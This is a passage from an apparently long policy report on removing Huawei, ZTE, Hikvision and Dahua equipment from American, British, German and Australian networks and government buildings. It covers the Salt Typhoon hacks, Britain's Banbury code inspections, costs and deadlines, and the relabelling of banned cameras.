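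In August 2025, security agencies from the United States and twelve other countries described how Chinese hackers had been getting into phone networks since at least 2021. Their advisory, the NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), says the hackers had considerable success with publicly known flaws. The agencies had not seen them use a zero-day, a flaw the maker does not yet know about. The flaws were in products from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, and one of the Cisco flaws dates from 2018.

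In a typical attack on a Cisco router, the hackers used one flaw to get past the login on the management page and create an administrator's account, and a second flaw to take full control of the router. They then added their own addresses to the router's list of accepted addresses and opened extra ports so they could return. On some routers, they copied passing traffic and sent it out through tunnels designed to look like normal network activity. CISA (2025) added that they often altered the routers' firmware, and that carriers find these routers difficult to monitor.

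The hackers could move from one network to another because phone companies connect directly and tend to trust those connections. T-Mobile says they reached its network this way. According to TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026), they entered through an outside provider's connection and posed as a trusted router on the edge of T-Mobile's network. The company says it stopped them before they reached calls or messages, but it has not released enough detail for outsiders to check. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the compromised system's cable.

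The advisory does not explain how hackers broke into each American carrier. It covers activity that only partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon, and the agencies admit they often don't know how the hackers first got in. Senator Maria Cantwell gave a similar account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, saying investigators had found weak passwords and routers missing patches that had been available for seven years.

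### The wrong weakness or a second door

The breaches are strong evidence that the US government spent its money and attention on the wrong problem. It committed almost $5 billion to removing equipment that nobody has publicly shown to have leaked anything in the United States, while the largest carriers had not installed free patches. Techdirt's *Congress Still Trying To Fund Plan To Rip Huawei Gear Out* (2024) notes that members of Congress accused Huawei of mass spying without much public evidence.

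In June 2022, a month before the FCC told rural carriers that it could pay only 40% of their costs, a report for CISA also warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. CISA kept the report secret for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if it had been public, Congress could have required security standards in time to prevent the hacks. That is probably too strong. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old system that phone networks use to communicate with each other, but former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used it for some early scouting, not to get in.

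The FCC introduced security rules for carriers after the hacks, then repealed them in November 2025 in favour of voluntary cooperation. A few months later, it refused to give small carriers more time to remove their Huawei equipment. AT&T and Verizon had still not given Cantwell proof that the hackers were gone.

Supporters of the ban can reply that the Salt Typhoon hackers had to break in, and that a supplier's help would have made the attack worse. The hackers left traces that defenders could look for, and T-Mobile found the hackers and removed them. If Huawei had maintained the same routers, the hackers might have logged in as maintenance staff, and a carrier would have needed Huawei's cooperation to remove them. Beijing could also have shut the network down far more easily.

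This argument is sound, but it mostly supports the early, informal pressure that kept Huawei out of the big carriers. That pressure cost the government almost nothing, though the carriers may have paid more for their equipment. The argument is much less relevant to the value of replacing rural towers a decade later. Rip and replace also cannot have driven the hackers to Cisco routers by taking away their access, because the hackers were active by 2021 and no carrier had removed any Huawei equipment before mid-2022.

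The hackers described in the advisory worked in several countries, including Britain, which still had Huawei equipment in its networks. Yet the advisory lists no Huawei products among those they exploited or those the agencies suspected they might target. Nokia, one of the companies replacing Huawei in America, is on the list of suspected targets. The hackers may not have needed Huawei's equipment, or spying through a supplier may leave nothing for investigators to find. The advisory does not contain enough evidence to tell which.

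Rip and replace therefore probably did little to protect politicians and officials from spying. Few of them use Viaero, and the hackers had other ways to reach those who use Verizon. The gain could be much larger around the missile fields. A hacked Cisco router cannot listen to military radio, so if the FBI was right about what the Huawei equipment could do, Beijing would find that access hard to replace. Removing the equipment also gives some protection against sabotage, though losing Viaero's network would affect about 110,000 customers, compared with the tens of millions who depend on a national carrier.

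A removal order can also miss equipment that belongs to other companies. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC denied or revoked the licences of three Chinese state phone companies. In August 2026 a House committee reported that they had still kept routers and connections in American data centres, and that these could have helped the Salt Typhoon hackers. ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup* says the committee relied on subpoenaed records, eight sworn interviews and network scans. This evidence does not show that the hackers used the routers or connections, and Beijing disputes the findings.

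### Who won the orders

American manufacturers could not supply most of the replacements, because by 2019 no American company made a full range of mobile network equipment. Lucent, AT&T's former manufacturing arm, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia bought the combined company ten years later. Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia's joint venture with Siemens in 2011. When Canada's Nortel went bankrupt, Ericsson bought much of its North American wireless business. The main companies outside China that could still deliver a complete system were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea.

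A rural carrier with a year to replace the equipment on every tower had good reason to buy the whole system from one supplier. The FCC checked whether costs were reasonable compared with the alternatives, but it did not push carriers towards American products. The later drone rule, by contrast, treats a Swedish or Korean factory as a risk. Rip and replace reduced dependence on China by relying on suppliers from allied countries, and it could start without waiting for an American industry to develop.

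Washington hoped open networks would create an American supplier of mobile network equipment. In a conventional mobile network, the radios on the tower and the software that controls them come from the same maker and work only with each other. An open network uses published standards for the connections between them, so a carrier could combine one company's radios with another's software. Supporters thought American companies, which are strong in software and chips, could enter the market without making everything themselves. In 2022 Congress set aside $1.5 billion to support the idea.

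The results by the end of 2025 were disappointing. The largest American order for open equipment, an AT&T contract worth up to about $14 billion, went to Ericsson in December 2023. Dish, a satellite television company, had built a new national 5G network on open principles with several American suppliers. In 2025 its parent, EchoStar, agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX and began to shut the network down. Mavenir, a leading American maker of open network software, had to restructure its debts the same year.

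Open networks also create a security problem, since a carrier that buys from five suppliers must check five sets of software updates, and the Salt Typhoon hacks showed that some carriers were not keeping up with updates from one supplier. Their advantage would come in the next dispute over a supplier, when a carrier could replace the suspect company's radios or software without rebuilding the whole tower. That would make a removal order cheaper and much faster to carry out.

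## Removing Huawei equipment from British and German networks

British carriers, unlike the largest American ones, bought heavily from Huawei. Its equipment has been in the country's fixed-line networks since 2005, and for the next 15 years the government tried to manage the risk without a ban. From 2010 it did this by reading Huawei's source code, the form of a program that engineers write and read. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, suggested that Britain may have examined Huawei more closely than any other supplier.

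### The inspection centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre. To limit the conflict of interest, the government required the centre's staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, to hold the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the electronic intelligence agency GCHQ that helps defend British networks, made the final decision on which products the staff examined. GCHQ also led the hiring of the centre's senior managers.

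The inspectors aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. They normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected carriers and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details until the carriers had protected themselves, as they did in 2019. The delay became more useful in 2021, when China's flaw-reporting rule took effect.

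An oversight board supervised the centre from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, the government and the carriers. The government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year. The auditors never found a major problem, but Huawei was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the inspectors requested in 2020. That year the board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products.

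### What the inspectors found

Reading source code is useful only if the network equipment runs the same code. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. If inspectors compile the code themselves and get a binary equivalent to the installed one, they know they read the right code. Otherwise, the manufacturer could have shown them one program and installed another.

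The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* gave only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment. Huawei's headquarters had sent HCSEC only part of the source code for its products until 2017, when it sent the rest. But Huawei's own engineers could not reliably produce the same binary twice from the same code. After a great deal of work, they managed it for one product, but no British carrier could install that version because it depended on other software that the carriers did not have.

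The cause was disorder in how Huawei built its software. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the computers that compiled the code were cluttered with leftovers from earlier work, and many of the tools were out of date. The inspectors also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment on a mast that communicates with phones. They found:

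- The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The newer one had only six copies, but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.
- About 11% of the direct calls to one common family of memory-copying functions used unsafe variants, which can let an attacker overwrite the equipment's memory. Huawei's own rules prohibited such functions.
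- In some places, programmers had written a function whose name said it was safe but which simply called the unsafe one. The board thought developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

Many Huawei products also ran on an old operating system that kept every program in the same area of memory, so a flaw in one program could give an attacker control of all of them. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to carriers in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase mainly to better inspection and to some badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had become worse.

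The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* described critical flaws in broadband equipment that were serious enough for carriers to take "extraordinary action". Huawei fixed them but introduced another major problem in doing so. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

The NCSC attributed the defects, which any capable attacker could exploit, to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) went further, saying in a statement by its chairman that the board's findings confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors. The inspectors could not have confirmed that, because they could not show that the code they had read was the code in use. Gilding, the former Australian official, had warned that inspection could fail in this way. The bad code gives an innocent explanation for the flaws, but it would also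 make it easy for a state to hide a planted flaw among hundreds of accidental ones.

Huawei made some improvements under pressure. It promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software, and by the end of 2019 the inspectors had matched eight binaries to their source code. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the board said Huawei had dealt with every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020. Carriers and Huawei had also updated or replaced 52% of the circuit boards that ran the old operating system. Another 23% had reached the end of their supported life and no longer counted toward the target, though they may have stayed in the network. The board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year.

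The Huawei watchdog's reports then stopped appearing for a while. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeated a claim in the *Telegraph* that Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible, had decided not to publish the next one.

### From a cap to a ban

On 28 January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei keep supplying the country's networks, within limits. In its advice to carriers, NCSC (2020) classed the company as a "high risk vendor", citing its large market share, its poor engineering, China's record of cyber attacks on Britain and the Chinese law that could compel it to cooperate with the state. Carriers were to keep Huawei out of the network core, the central systems that identify customers and direct their calls and data, and away from sites important to national security. Elsewhere it could supply at most 35% of a carrier's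 5G or full-fibre network. The cap balanced the risk from Huawei against the risk of depending on too few suppliers, and carriers had three years to meet it.

On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, barring factories anywhere from using American technology to make Huawei-designed chips without an American licence. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) analysed how the company might respond.

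Huawei could buy standard processors from another company, but it would have to fit them into products designed around its own chips. The NCSC did not trust Huawei's engineers to do this safely, and the US government could easily extend the sanctions to cover those processors too. Or Huawei could develop chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. The inspectors would then have to check unfamiliar design tools as well as the products made with them, and their centre was already struggling to recruit.

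The sanctions also threatened the inspections directly. The Banbury centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also under sanctions, so Huawei might break American law by sending it products to examine. The government and Huawei solved this by moving the centre into a separate company in November 2020.

On 14 July 2020 ministers announced that carriers could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and had to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) gave the sanctions as the reason. Nobody announced finding a backdoor, and the January policy had left open the possibility that further sanctions would change the advice. The US government and some Conservative members of Parliament had also been pressing for a ban, so the technical argument may not have been the only one that persuaded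 ministers.

That argument also explains why Britain should not buy redesigned equipment, but it does not explain why carriers should remove installed equipment, which the sanctions had not altered. The NCSC was willing to keep overseeing existing 5G equipment, and it warned that quickly removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks would be riskier than leaving it in place. Quick removal would also distract carriers from the broader cyber threats that the NCSC considered the greatest danger to British networks. By requiring removal only from 5G networks and allowing seven years for it, ministers avoided much of that risk.

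Britain was more lenient with broadband because Nokia was Huawei's only established rival in fibre equipment. Carriers could keep Huawei in up to 35% of a full-fibre network, so a good deal of its equipment will remain in use even if they fully meet the 2027 removal deadline.

### Costs and missed dates

Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, gave Parliament an estimate in the House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020):

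| Decision | Extra cost | Extra delay to 5G |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 limits | Up to £1 billion | One year |
| Ban on buying from 2021 | Up to £500 million | One year |
| Removal by 2027 | "Hundreds of millions" | Further delay |
| Total | Up to £2 billion | Two to three years |

Removing installed equipment therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the total. Matt Warman, a junior minister, told Parliament in a written answer that industry would bear the cost (Warman (2020), in *Telecommunications*). BT, the former state monopoly and the carrier with the most to replace, put its own cost at about £500 million. In another written answer, Warman said the government could not publish its modelling because it contained commercially sensitive information (Warman (2020)). Outsiders cannot check the government's figure or tell how much of the predicted delay happened.

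The government had no legal power to enforce the plan until Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in 2021. In October 2022 ministers sent binding orders to 35 carriers, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Carriers had to remove Huawei equipment from sensitive sites by 28 January 2023. The government moved the deadline for removing it from the network core from January to December 2023, and the deadline for meeting the 35% fibre cap from July to October 2023, because a few carriers said the earlier dates could cause outages. BT's chief executive, Philip Jansen, had publicly warned of outages, according to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*.

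BT missed even the later date. It told Mobile World Live that it had moved all 4G and 5G traffic off Huawei's core equipment but had not finished with 2G and 3G, which made up less than 1% of the total. BNN Bloomberg reported that BT gave no completion date and that carriers in breach could face fines of up to 10% of revenue or £100,000 a day. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), BT's rival Vodafone had no Huawei equipment in its core, and Three and Virgin Media had already replaced theirs.

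The removal of Huawei equipment may still be slowing service for customers. Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, reported an analysis by Ben Poskaitis of the connectivity company NetCov, who linked London's weak 5G performance to the removal. The explanation is plausible, since a carrier replacing equipment on its masts has less time and money to improve coverage. But London is also crowded, which makes new mast sites hard to find, and the comparison with UK rivals does not separate these causes.

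It is hard to tell how close Britain is to finishing, because nobody appears to publish a running count of the 5G sites that still use Huawei equipment, as the FCC does for rip-and-replace projects. In its 2024–25 security report, the telecoms regulator Ofcom described carriers' progress on a general code of 258 security measures, which they have until March 2028 to complete.

### The plan for new suppliers

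Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei were Britain's three main suppliers of mobile network equipment before the ban. The ban addressed one security problem but left only two of them, which the NCSC warned would make the networks less secure and less resilient, because a fault or a commercial failure at one company could affect much of the country.

In November 2020 the British government announced a £250 million plan to attract more suppliers. It hoped to bring in established companies such as Samsung and Japan's NEC and to support open networks, which Washington also backed. In December 2021 the government and the four mobile operators set a goal of carrying 35% of traffic over open networks by 2030.

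Vodafone did the most to pursue open equipment, which it planned to use at about 2,500 sites, mostly in Wales and south-west England, where it had to replace Huawei equipment anyway. It chose Samsung as a main supplier, which gave Britain a third supplier of mobile equipment, but on a small scale. BT divided its work between Nokia and Ericsson. After Vodafone merged its British business with Three in 2025, the new company awarded its main network contracts to Ericsson and Nokia.

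The ban's deadline worked against the government's plan for carriers to try new suppliers. Carriers had to replace thousands of working sites by a fixed date, so they chose companies that could supply complete, proven systems at once. A longer deadline might have brought in more new suppliers, but it would have left Huawei's equipment on the masts for longer.

Fibre broadband has done better. Openreach, BT's network subsidiary, took on the American company Adtran as a third supplier alongside Nokia and Huawei. The NCSC warned in 2020 that Adtran would need time to expand, which was one reason it wanted a transition period for fibre.

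### Germany's narrower agreement

Germany depended on Huawei even more than Britain did. The Danish consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Chinese companies had supplied 59% of Germany's 5G radio equipment. German governments argued for years about whether to exclude these companies. The interior ministry worried more about security, while the operators and some other ministries worried more about cost and relations with China.

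In July 2024 Germany's interior minister, Nancy Faeser, announced that Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica had agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029, they must also replace the two companies' critical management systems in the access and transport networks, which connect phones to the masts and the masts to the core. Antennas, radios and other hardware on the masts can stay.

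The agreement targets the software that manages the equipment. This software can change the settings of thousands of base stations at once and install updates on them, so whoever controls it could switch off a large part of the network. Putting a German operator or a European supplier in charge of it removes Huawei's easiest way to do that. But the radios still run Huawei's software and need its security fixes. An operator can inspect an update before installing it, but Britain's experience suggests that inspectors may struggle to work out what a Huawei update contains.

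Most of Germany's Huawei radio equipment may therefore remain after 2029. Strand Consult's estimate predates the agreement, but operators have little reason under it to reduce Huawei's share before the equipment wears out. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in November 2025 that he would not allow Huawei components in the future 6G network. That ban would gradually reduce Germany's dependence on Huawei without requiring operators to scrap working 5G equipment.

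### The European Commission's proposal

The European Union began with a voluntary "5G toolbox", which its members agreed on in January 2020. The recommended security measures included restricting high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts of the network. The European Commission reported that by June 2023 only ten of the 27 member countries had used their powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers. It also said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers.

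In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to require mobile operators to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment from key parts of their networks. The EU would identify high-risk countries and suppliers, and operators would then have 36 months to comply. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it takes effect. If it became law in 2027 and a list naming Huawei followed immediately, operators would have until 2030, three years after the British deadline.

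In Germany, much depends on which parts the final law defines as key. A definition that includes radios would override the 2024 agreement and force operators to replace equipment they had expected to keep. They might then have bought new management systems for radios they had to throw away a year or so later.

### Speed, cost and security

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | July 2020 | July 2024 |
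| Core cleared | End of 2023, missed by BT | Due by end of 2026 |
| 5G radios | Out by end of 2027 | May stay |
| Management systems | Out with the rest by end of 2027 | Replaced by end of 2029 |

Britain is moving faster and going further than Germany, at an estimated cost of up to £2 billion. That was about $2.5 billion at the time, or half of what the FCC approved for small carriers in the United States. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the British one includes the cost of the January 2020 limits and the American one covers mainly rural networks. British carriers could also combine much of the work with 5G upgrades they had to make anyway. Germany's agreement is probably much cheaper, because radio equipment is spread across tens of thousands of sites and most of it can stay until the operators want to replace it.

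The value of Britain's extra spending depends on how much of the access China gets through Huawei equipment runs through the radios. Suppose, using invented figures in the earlier yardstick, that half of China's access to a country's phone network runs through Huawei equipment (a = 0.5) and that hackers regain half of whatever they lose (s = 0.5). Removing all the equipment then cuts China's access by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 25%. If the core and management systems account for 40 of those 50 percentage points, Germany gets a 20% cut for a fraction of the price. If Gilding is right that mature 5G spreads sensitive functions to the edge of the network, they might account for only 25 points, and Germany would get 12.5%.

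Neither government has published a measurement that shows whether removing Huawei equipment made its networks more secure. A fall in attacks by Salt Typhoon and similar hackers would not show this either, because they are not known to have used Huawei equipment. Britain has no public inspection of Ericsson or Nokia like the one of Huawei in Banbury, so it knows in detail how bad Huawei's software was but not how much better the replacement is. The Banbury team could compare the two by counting the flaws in a Nokia base station.

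The best-documented security improvements in either country came from the inspections. The Banbury centre found flaws in equipment that millions of people were using, and Huawei fixed them. Inspection cannot stop Beijing from ordering Huawei to disable a network or from cutting off spare parts, and removal protects better against both. But American sanctions caused the supply crisis that ended Britain's policy of managing the risk. The NCSC was worried enough about further sanctions to recommend that Britain develop its own ability to repair Huawei equipment.

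## Hikvision and Dahua cameras in government buildings

Government offices often can't tell who made their security cameras, because other companies sell products from Hikvision and Dahua, two of the world's largest camera makers, under dozens of names. Phone companies, by contrast, know which of their base stations came from Huawei because they bought them directly. Starting in August 2019, Section 889 barred US agencies from buying Hikvision or Dahua equipment. Within months, the Air Force bought a Hikvision camera system, according to purchase records examined by The Intercept (2021). The Air Force said it had bought the system before the ban took effect, but the records show that the sale took place more than a month after.

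### What officials feared

Vicky Hartzler, a Republican congresswoman who helped write the camera ban, said she wanted to prevent China from creating a surveillance network inside federal agencies. Recognition software increases that risk because a spy who obtains the footage can search thousands of hours of it for one face or number plate. When Britain restricted the cameras in 2022, its government cited their "increasing capability and connectivity".

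No government has published evidence that either company spied through its cameras. The Intercept noted that, as of July 2021, American officials had not publicly accused either company of planting a backdoor. Hikvision told Reuters in 2022 that it could not pass its customers' data to third parties (RNZ, 2022).

The makers' work in Xinjiang is better established. Both companies helped build the surveillance networks that China uses to track and repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and the US Commerce Department barred American firms from selling to the two companies because of it. This is a good reason not to give them money, but a ban on buying is enough for that, since removing cameras that agencies have already paid for doesn't recover any money from the makers.

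### A flaw that anyone could use

The cameras' poor security is also well documented. In 2021 a researcher disclosed a flaw, CVE-2021-36260, in several Hikvision models. These cameras run a web server so that their owners can open a settings page in a browser. The server passed some of the text it received to the camera's operating system without checking it, so an attacker could put a command in a web request and the camera would run it without requiring a password.

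According to Dark Reading's *Thousands of Organizations Remain at Risk From Critical Zero-Click IP Camera Bug*, an attacker who exploited the bug in Hikvision cameras had more control over a camera than its owner did. The attacker could watch the video or use the camera to attack other machines on its network. CISA wanted federal agencies to install Hikvision's fix by 24 January 2022. Section 889 had banned new purchases more than two years earlier, but it did not require agencies to remove cameras they already owned.

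Anyone who could reach an unpatched camera over the internet could use the flaw. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, reported that by December 2021 criminals were using it to add cameras to a botnet, a group of hijacked devices that floods websites with traffic. GCVE's *CVE-2021-36260* shows that security researchers' decoy devices were still recording attempts to use the flaw in October 2026.

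Dahua's cameras have been no harder to hijack than Hikvision's. *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026) describes one operator who took over more than 14,000 Dahua cameras in five weeks in June and July 2026, most heavily in Ukraine and Russia.

States also break into cameras. *The Remediation Gap in Civilian Camera Security* (Ruzic, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that Israeli intelligence spent years watching through nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras to learn the routines of the Iranian leader's guards. When war broke out in 2026, attackers linked to Iran tried to break into Hikvision and Dahua cameras across the Middle East. Neither Israeli intelligence nor these attackers are known to have had help from a camera maker.

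On the earlier yardstick, s is probably high for cameras, because a spy service that loses a manufacturer's help can still break in the way other hackers do. American cameras get hacked too. In March 2021 hackers got into thousands of cameras sold by Verkada, a Californian company. A manufacturer's help would still be useful to a spy service, since it could work even on cameras with every security fix installed. The cheapest protection against attackers with or without that help is to keep cameras on a separate network with no connection to the internet.

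### One factory, many brands

A company can sell a range of forty cameras without owning a factory. It buys finished cameras from a large manufacturer, changes the colours and logo in the software, and prints its own box. IP Security Depot, a camera seller that explains the practice on its blog, says this is normal and legal in electronics, and that Hikvision and Dahua were among the biggest suppliers. It warns that a buyer who checks only the logos has not checked who made the cameras.

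IPVM's *US Army Base To Buy Banned Honeywell Surveillance* names Honeywell, UTC and Stanley among dozens of US companies that put their own labels on the banned makers' products. IPVM, a trade publication that tests security cameras, has done most of the investigative work on relabelling.

Relabelling also hides security flaws from the people who need to fix them. The Honeywell model that the Army base wanted had a flaw, introduced by Dahua, that allowed eavesdropping. IPVM says Honeywell disclosed the flaw only after IPVM complained publicly. Until then, a Honeywell customer who read a warning about Dahua cameras would have had no reason to think it applied to their own.

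### The Aventura case

In the best-documented case, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Aventura Technologies, a company on Long Island, and seven current and former employees on 7 November 2019 with selling Chinese surveillance equipment as American-made (Department of Justice, *Aventura Technologies, Inc. and its Senior Management Charged with Fraud, Money Laundering*, 2019). The equipment had known security weaknesses. It went to dozens of Army, Navy and Air Force bases, to Energy Department facilities and to aircraft carriers, according to Hays (2019) of the Associated Press.

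Aventura Technologies' scheme ran from 2006 to 2019 and brought in more than $112 million, The Washington Times (2024) reported. At least $20.7 million of the company's sales were to US government customers, according to Reuters' *Aventura Technologies, which supplies US military, charged with selling illegal Chinese surveillance*. The company pleaded guilty in March 2024 to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud and to illegal importation (IRS, *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation*, 2024).

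Military buyers relied on a "Made in USA" label that was false for 13 years. The fraud came to light after someone spotted the badge of a Chinese security service in a device's software. Prosecutors said people in China knew about the fraud, but did not allege that the Chinese government had broken into anything through the equipment. Section 889 took effect only in the last months of the fraud and would not have stopped it, since a seller willing to fake the country of origin would also have been willing to certify that the maker was not on a list.

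### Banned cameras on the government's own website

Federal agencies buy much of their everyday equipment through GSA Advantage, an online shop run by the General Services Administration. In 2017 IPVM found that sellers there had falsely described about 1,400 Hikvision products as made in the United States. It later reported in *Dahua and Hikvision Products Illegally Sold To US Government GSA* that the problem was continuing with both makers' products. Hikvision and Dahua said they had sold nothing to the GSA and were ordering the sellers to stop.

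IPVM and The Intercept then went through purchase records from after the ban and found that the Army, Navy, Air Force, Department of Veterans Affairs and the defence secretary's office had all bought relabelled Hikvision or Dahua equipment. In September 2020 the Army bought a video recorder under the brand name Amcrest to store footage of fish at a project near Walla Walla, Washington. The buyers had checked that neither the brand nor the reseller was banned. IPVM concluded that the recorder was a Dahua model with a different front panel, because it had identical sockets on the back and nearly identical software. Amcrest confirmed that its products could not legally be sold to the federal government, which the reseller said it had not known.

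In May 2020 the Air Force bought Lorex cameras from a reseller in Virginia, although Dahua had owned the brand since 2018. Senator Rubio (2022) complained to the General Services Administration that agencies had kept buying Lorex products through its website until May 2021, 21 months after the ban took effect.

These sales got through because sellers certify their own products. Denise Buczek, a consultant to companies that sell through the site, told The Intercept that nine times out of ten, the agency does not investigate a reseller's claim to be the manufacturer. The journalists found individual purchases and did not estimate what share of the government's cameras are relabelled. The Chinese government has no use for footage of fish, but the Army's check would also have missed the same camera outside a command post.

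Relabelled cameras have also reached ordinary buyers. The distributor ADI sold Dahua-made cameras under its own brand, Capture. In August 2026, ADI and its parent company, Resideo, agreed to stop selling Hikvision and Dahua products in Nebraska and to fund refunds, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI* (2026).

The FCC's new rule on components applies to the parts inside a device, whatever its brand. It took effect on 13 October 2026, and nine days later the FCC first used it, to block a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon (Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). IPVM partly dismantled a Honeywell camera from a line sold on GSA Advantage and found a Huawei chip of the same family. The new rule would block that camera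 if Honeywell applied to sell it today, but it doesn't affect those already installed.

### Australia counts its cameras

James Paterson, an Australian opposition senator, asked government departments and agencies how many Hikvision and Dahua devices they had. On 9 February 2023, Paterson (2023) announced that they had reported at least 913 cameras, intercoms, door-entry systems and video recorders at 250 sites. The sites included buildings used by the departments of defence and foreign affairs and the attorney-general. The government said the same day that Defence would remove its devices, according to Michigan Public's *Following the U.S., Australia says it will remove Chinese-made surveillance cameras* (2023).

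Defence then searched its own buildings and found 435 devices. The government therefore had at least 913 in total, or at least 1,348 if Defence had included none of the 435 in its first answer. Senator Paterson later reported that a Defence official said staff had removed as many as they could immediately. Staff needed specialist equipment to reach some, and they left others running for reasons such as workplace safety. The department expected to remove the rest by 30 June.

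Within months, one senator's questions led to a count of the devices, a list of their locations and a deadline. But departments reported on themselves, and any that identified devices only by the displayed brand name would have missed the relabelled ones.

### Britain's instruction to departments

On 24 November 2022 Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told British departments to stop installing surveillance equipment at sensitive sites if its maker was subject to China's National Intelligence Law (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The instruction covered every Chinese manufacturer, whereas Section 889 names two camera makers, but it did not apply to most of the public sector. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2022) had found that more than 60% of public bodies used Chinese state-owned cameras, and it wanted the protection extended to everyone.

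Ministers also promised Parliament a yearly update. In November 2025 the government reported that all the sensitive sites "originally identified" with such equipment had finished replacing it, which took three years (Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025)). The statement did not give the number of sites or cameras, so Parliament could not tell how much equipment departments had replaced. It also covered only the sites found in the first search.

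The quality of that search matters as much as the removal. Suppose an agency has 120 cameras from banned makers, 90 under the makers' own names and 30 relabelled. If it finds and removes only the 90, it can truthfully report removing every camera it identified, but the share removed (r in the yardstick) is 75%. The remaining 30 may be the riskier ones, because nobody is watching for warnings about them. A purchasing ban without a count would not identify even the 90.

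### How many remain in the United States

The US government does not appear to have published a count like Australia's, so outsiders rely on internet scans and trade data. Top10VPN's *Global Locations of Hikvision & Dahua Surveillance Cameras* found these cameras on more than six million networks outside China, over a tenth of them (more than 600,000) in the United States. One network can have many cameras, so the number of cameras is probably several times higher.

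HKCERT reports that, in a separate analysis, the security firm CYFIRMA examined 285,000 Hikvision web servers and found about 80,000 (28%) still vulnerable to the 2021 flaw. Most of the vulnerable servers were in China and the United States.

Scans find only devices that respond over the public internet, so they miss cameras behind well-run firewalls, which careful agencies are more likely to have. They also usually can't show whether a camera belongs to a government office or a private business. Scans can mislead about risk as well. In a 2026 scan, Mysterium VPN found that only 0.06% of Hikvision-branded cameras let anyone see their images without a password, compared with 27% of cheap recorders of a type associated with HiSilicon chips. Replacing a Hikvision camera with one from an obscure brand could easily make an office less secure.

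Trade data suggest that Americans were still installing the cameras in 2026. The software company JVSG collects anonymous data from a tool professionals use to design camera systems. Its figures for the first half of 2026, published in a&s Adria's *JVSG*, ranked Hikvision third in North America, behind Axis of Sweden and Hanwha Vision of South Korea. Some of the systems designed with the tool may never have been built. But small American installers also told the FCC in 2026 that they had stock to sell, including one with $500,000 worth of Hikvision equipment. Another said Hikvision accounted for all its revenue.

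The FCC's 2022 ban covered only new models, so older Hikvision and Dahua cameras could still be sold. In June 2026 the agency also banned imports and sales of older models, but for Hikvision and Dahua this applies only when the buyer will use them for purposes such as public safety or guarding government buildings. A shopkeeper can still legally buy one. The June order also left power stations free to buy them, because a court had struck down the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" in 2024 and the agency suspended that part of the ban until it adopted a new definition.

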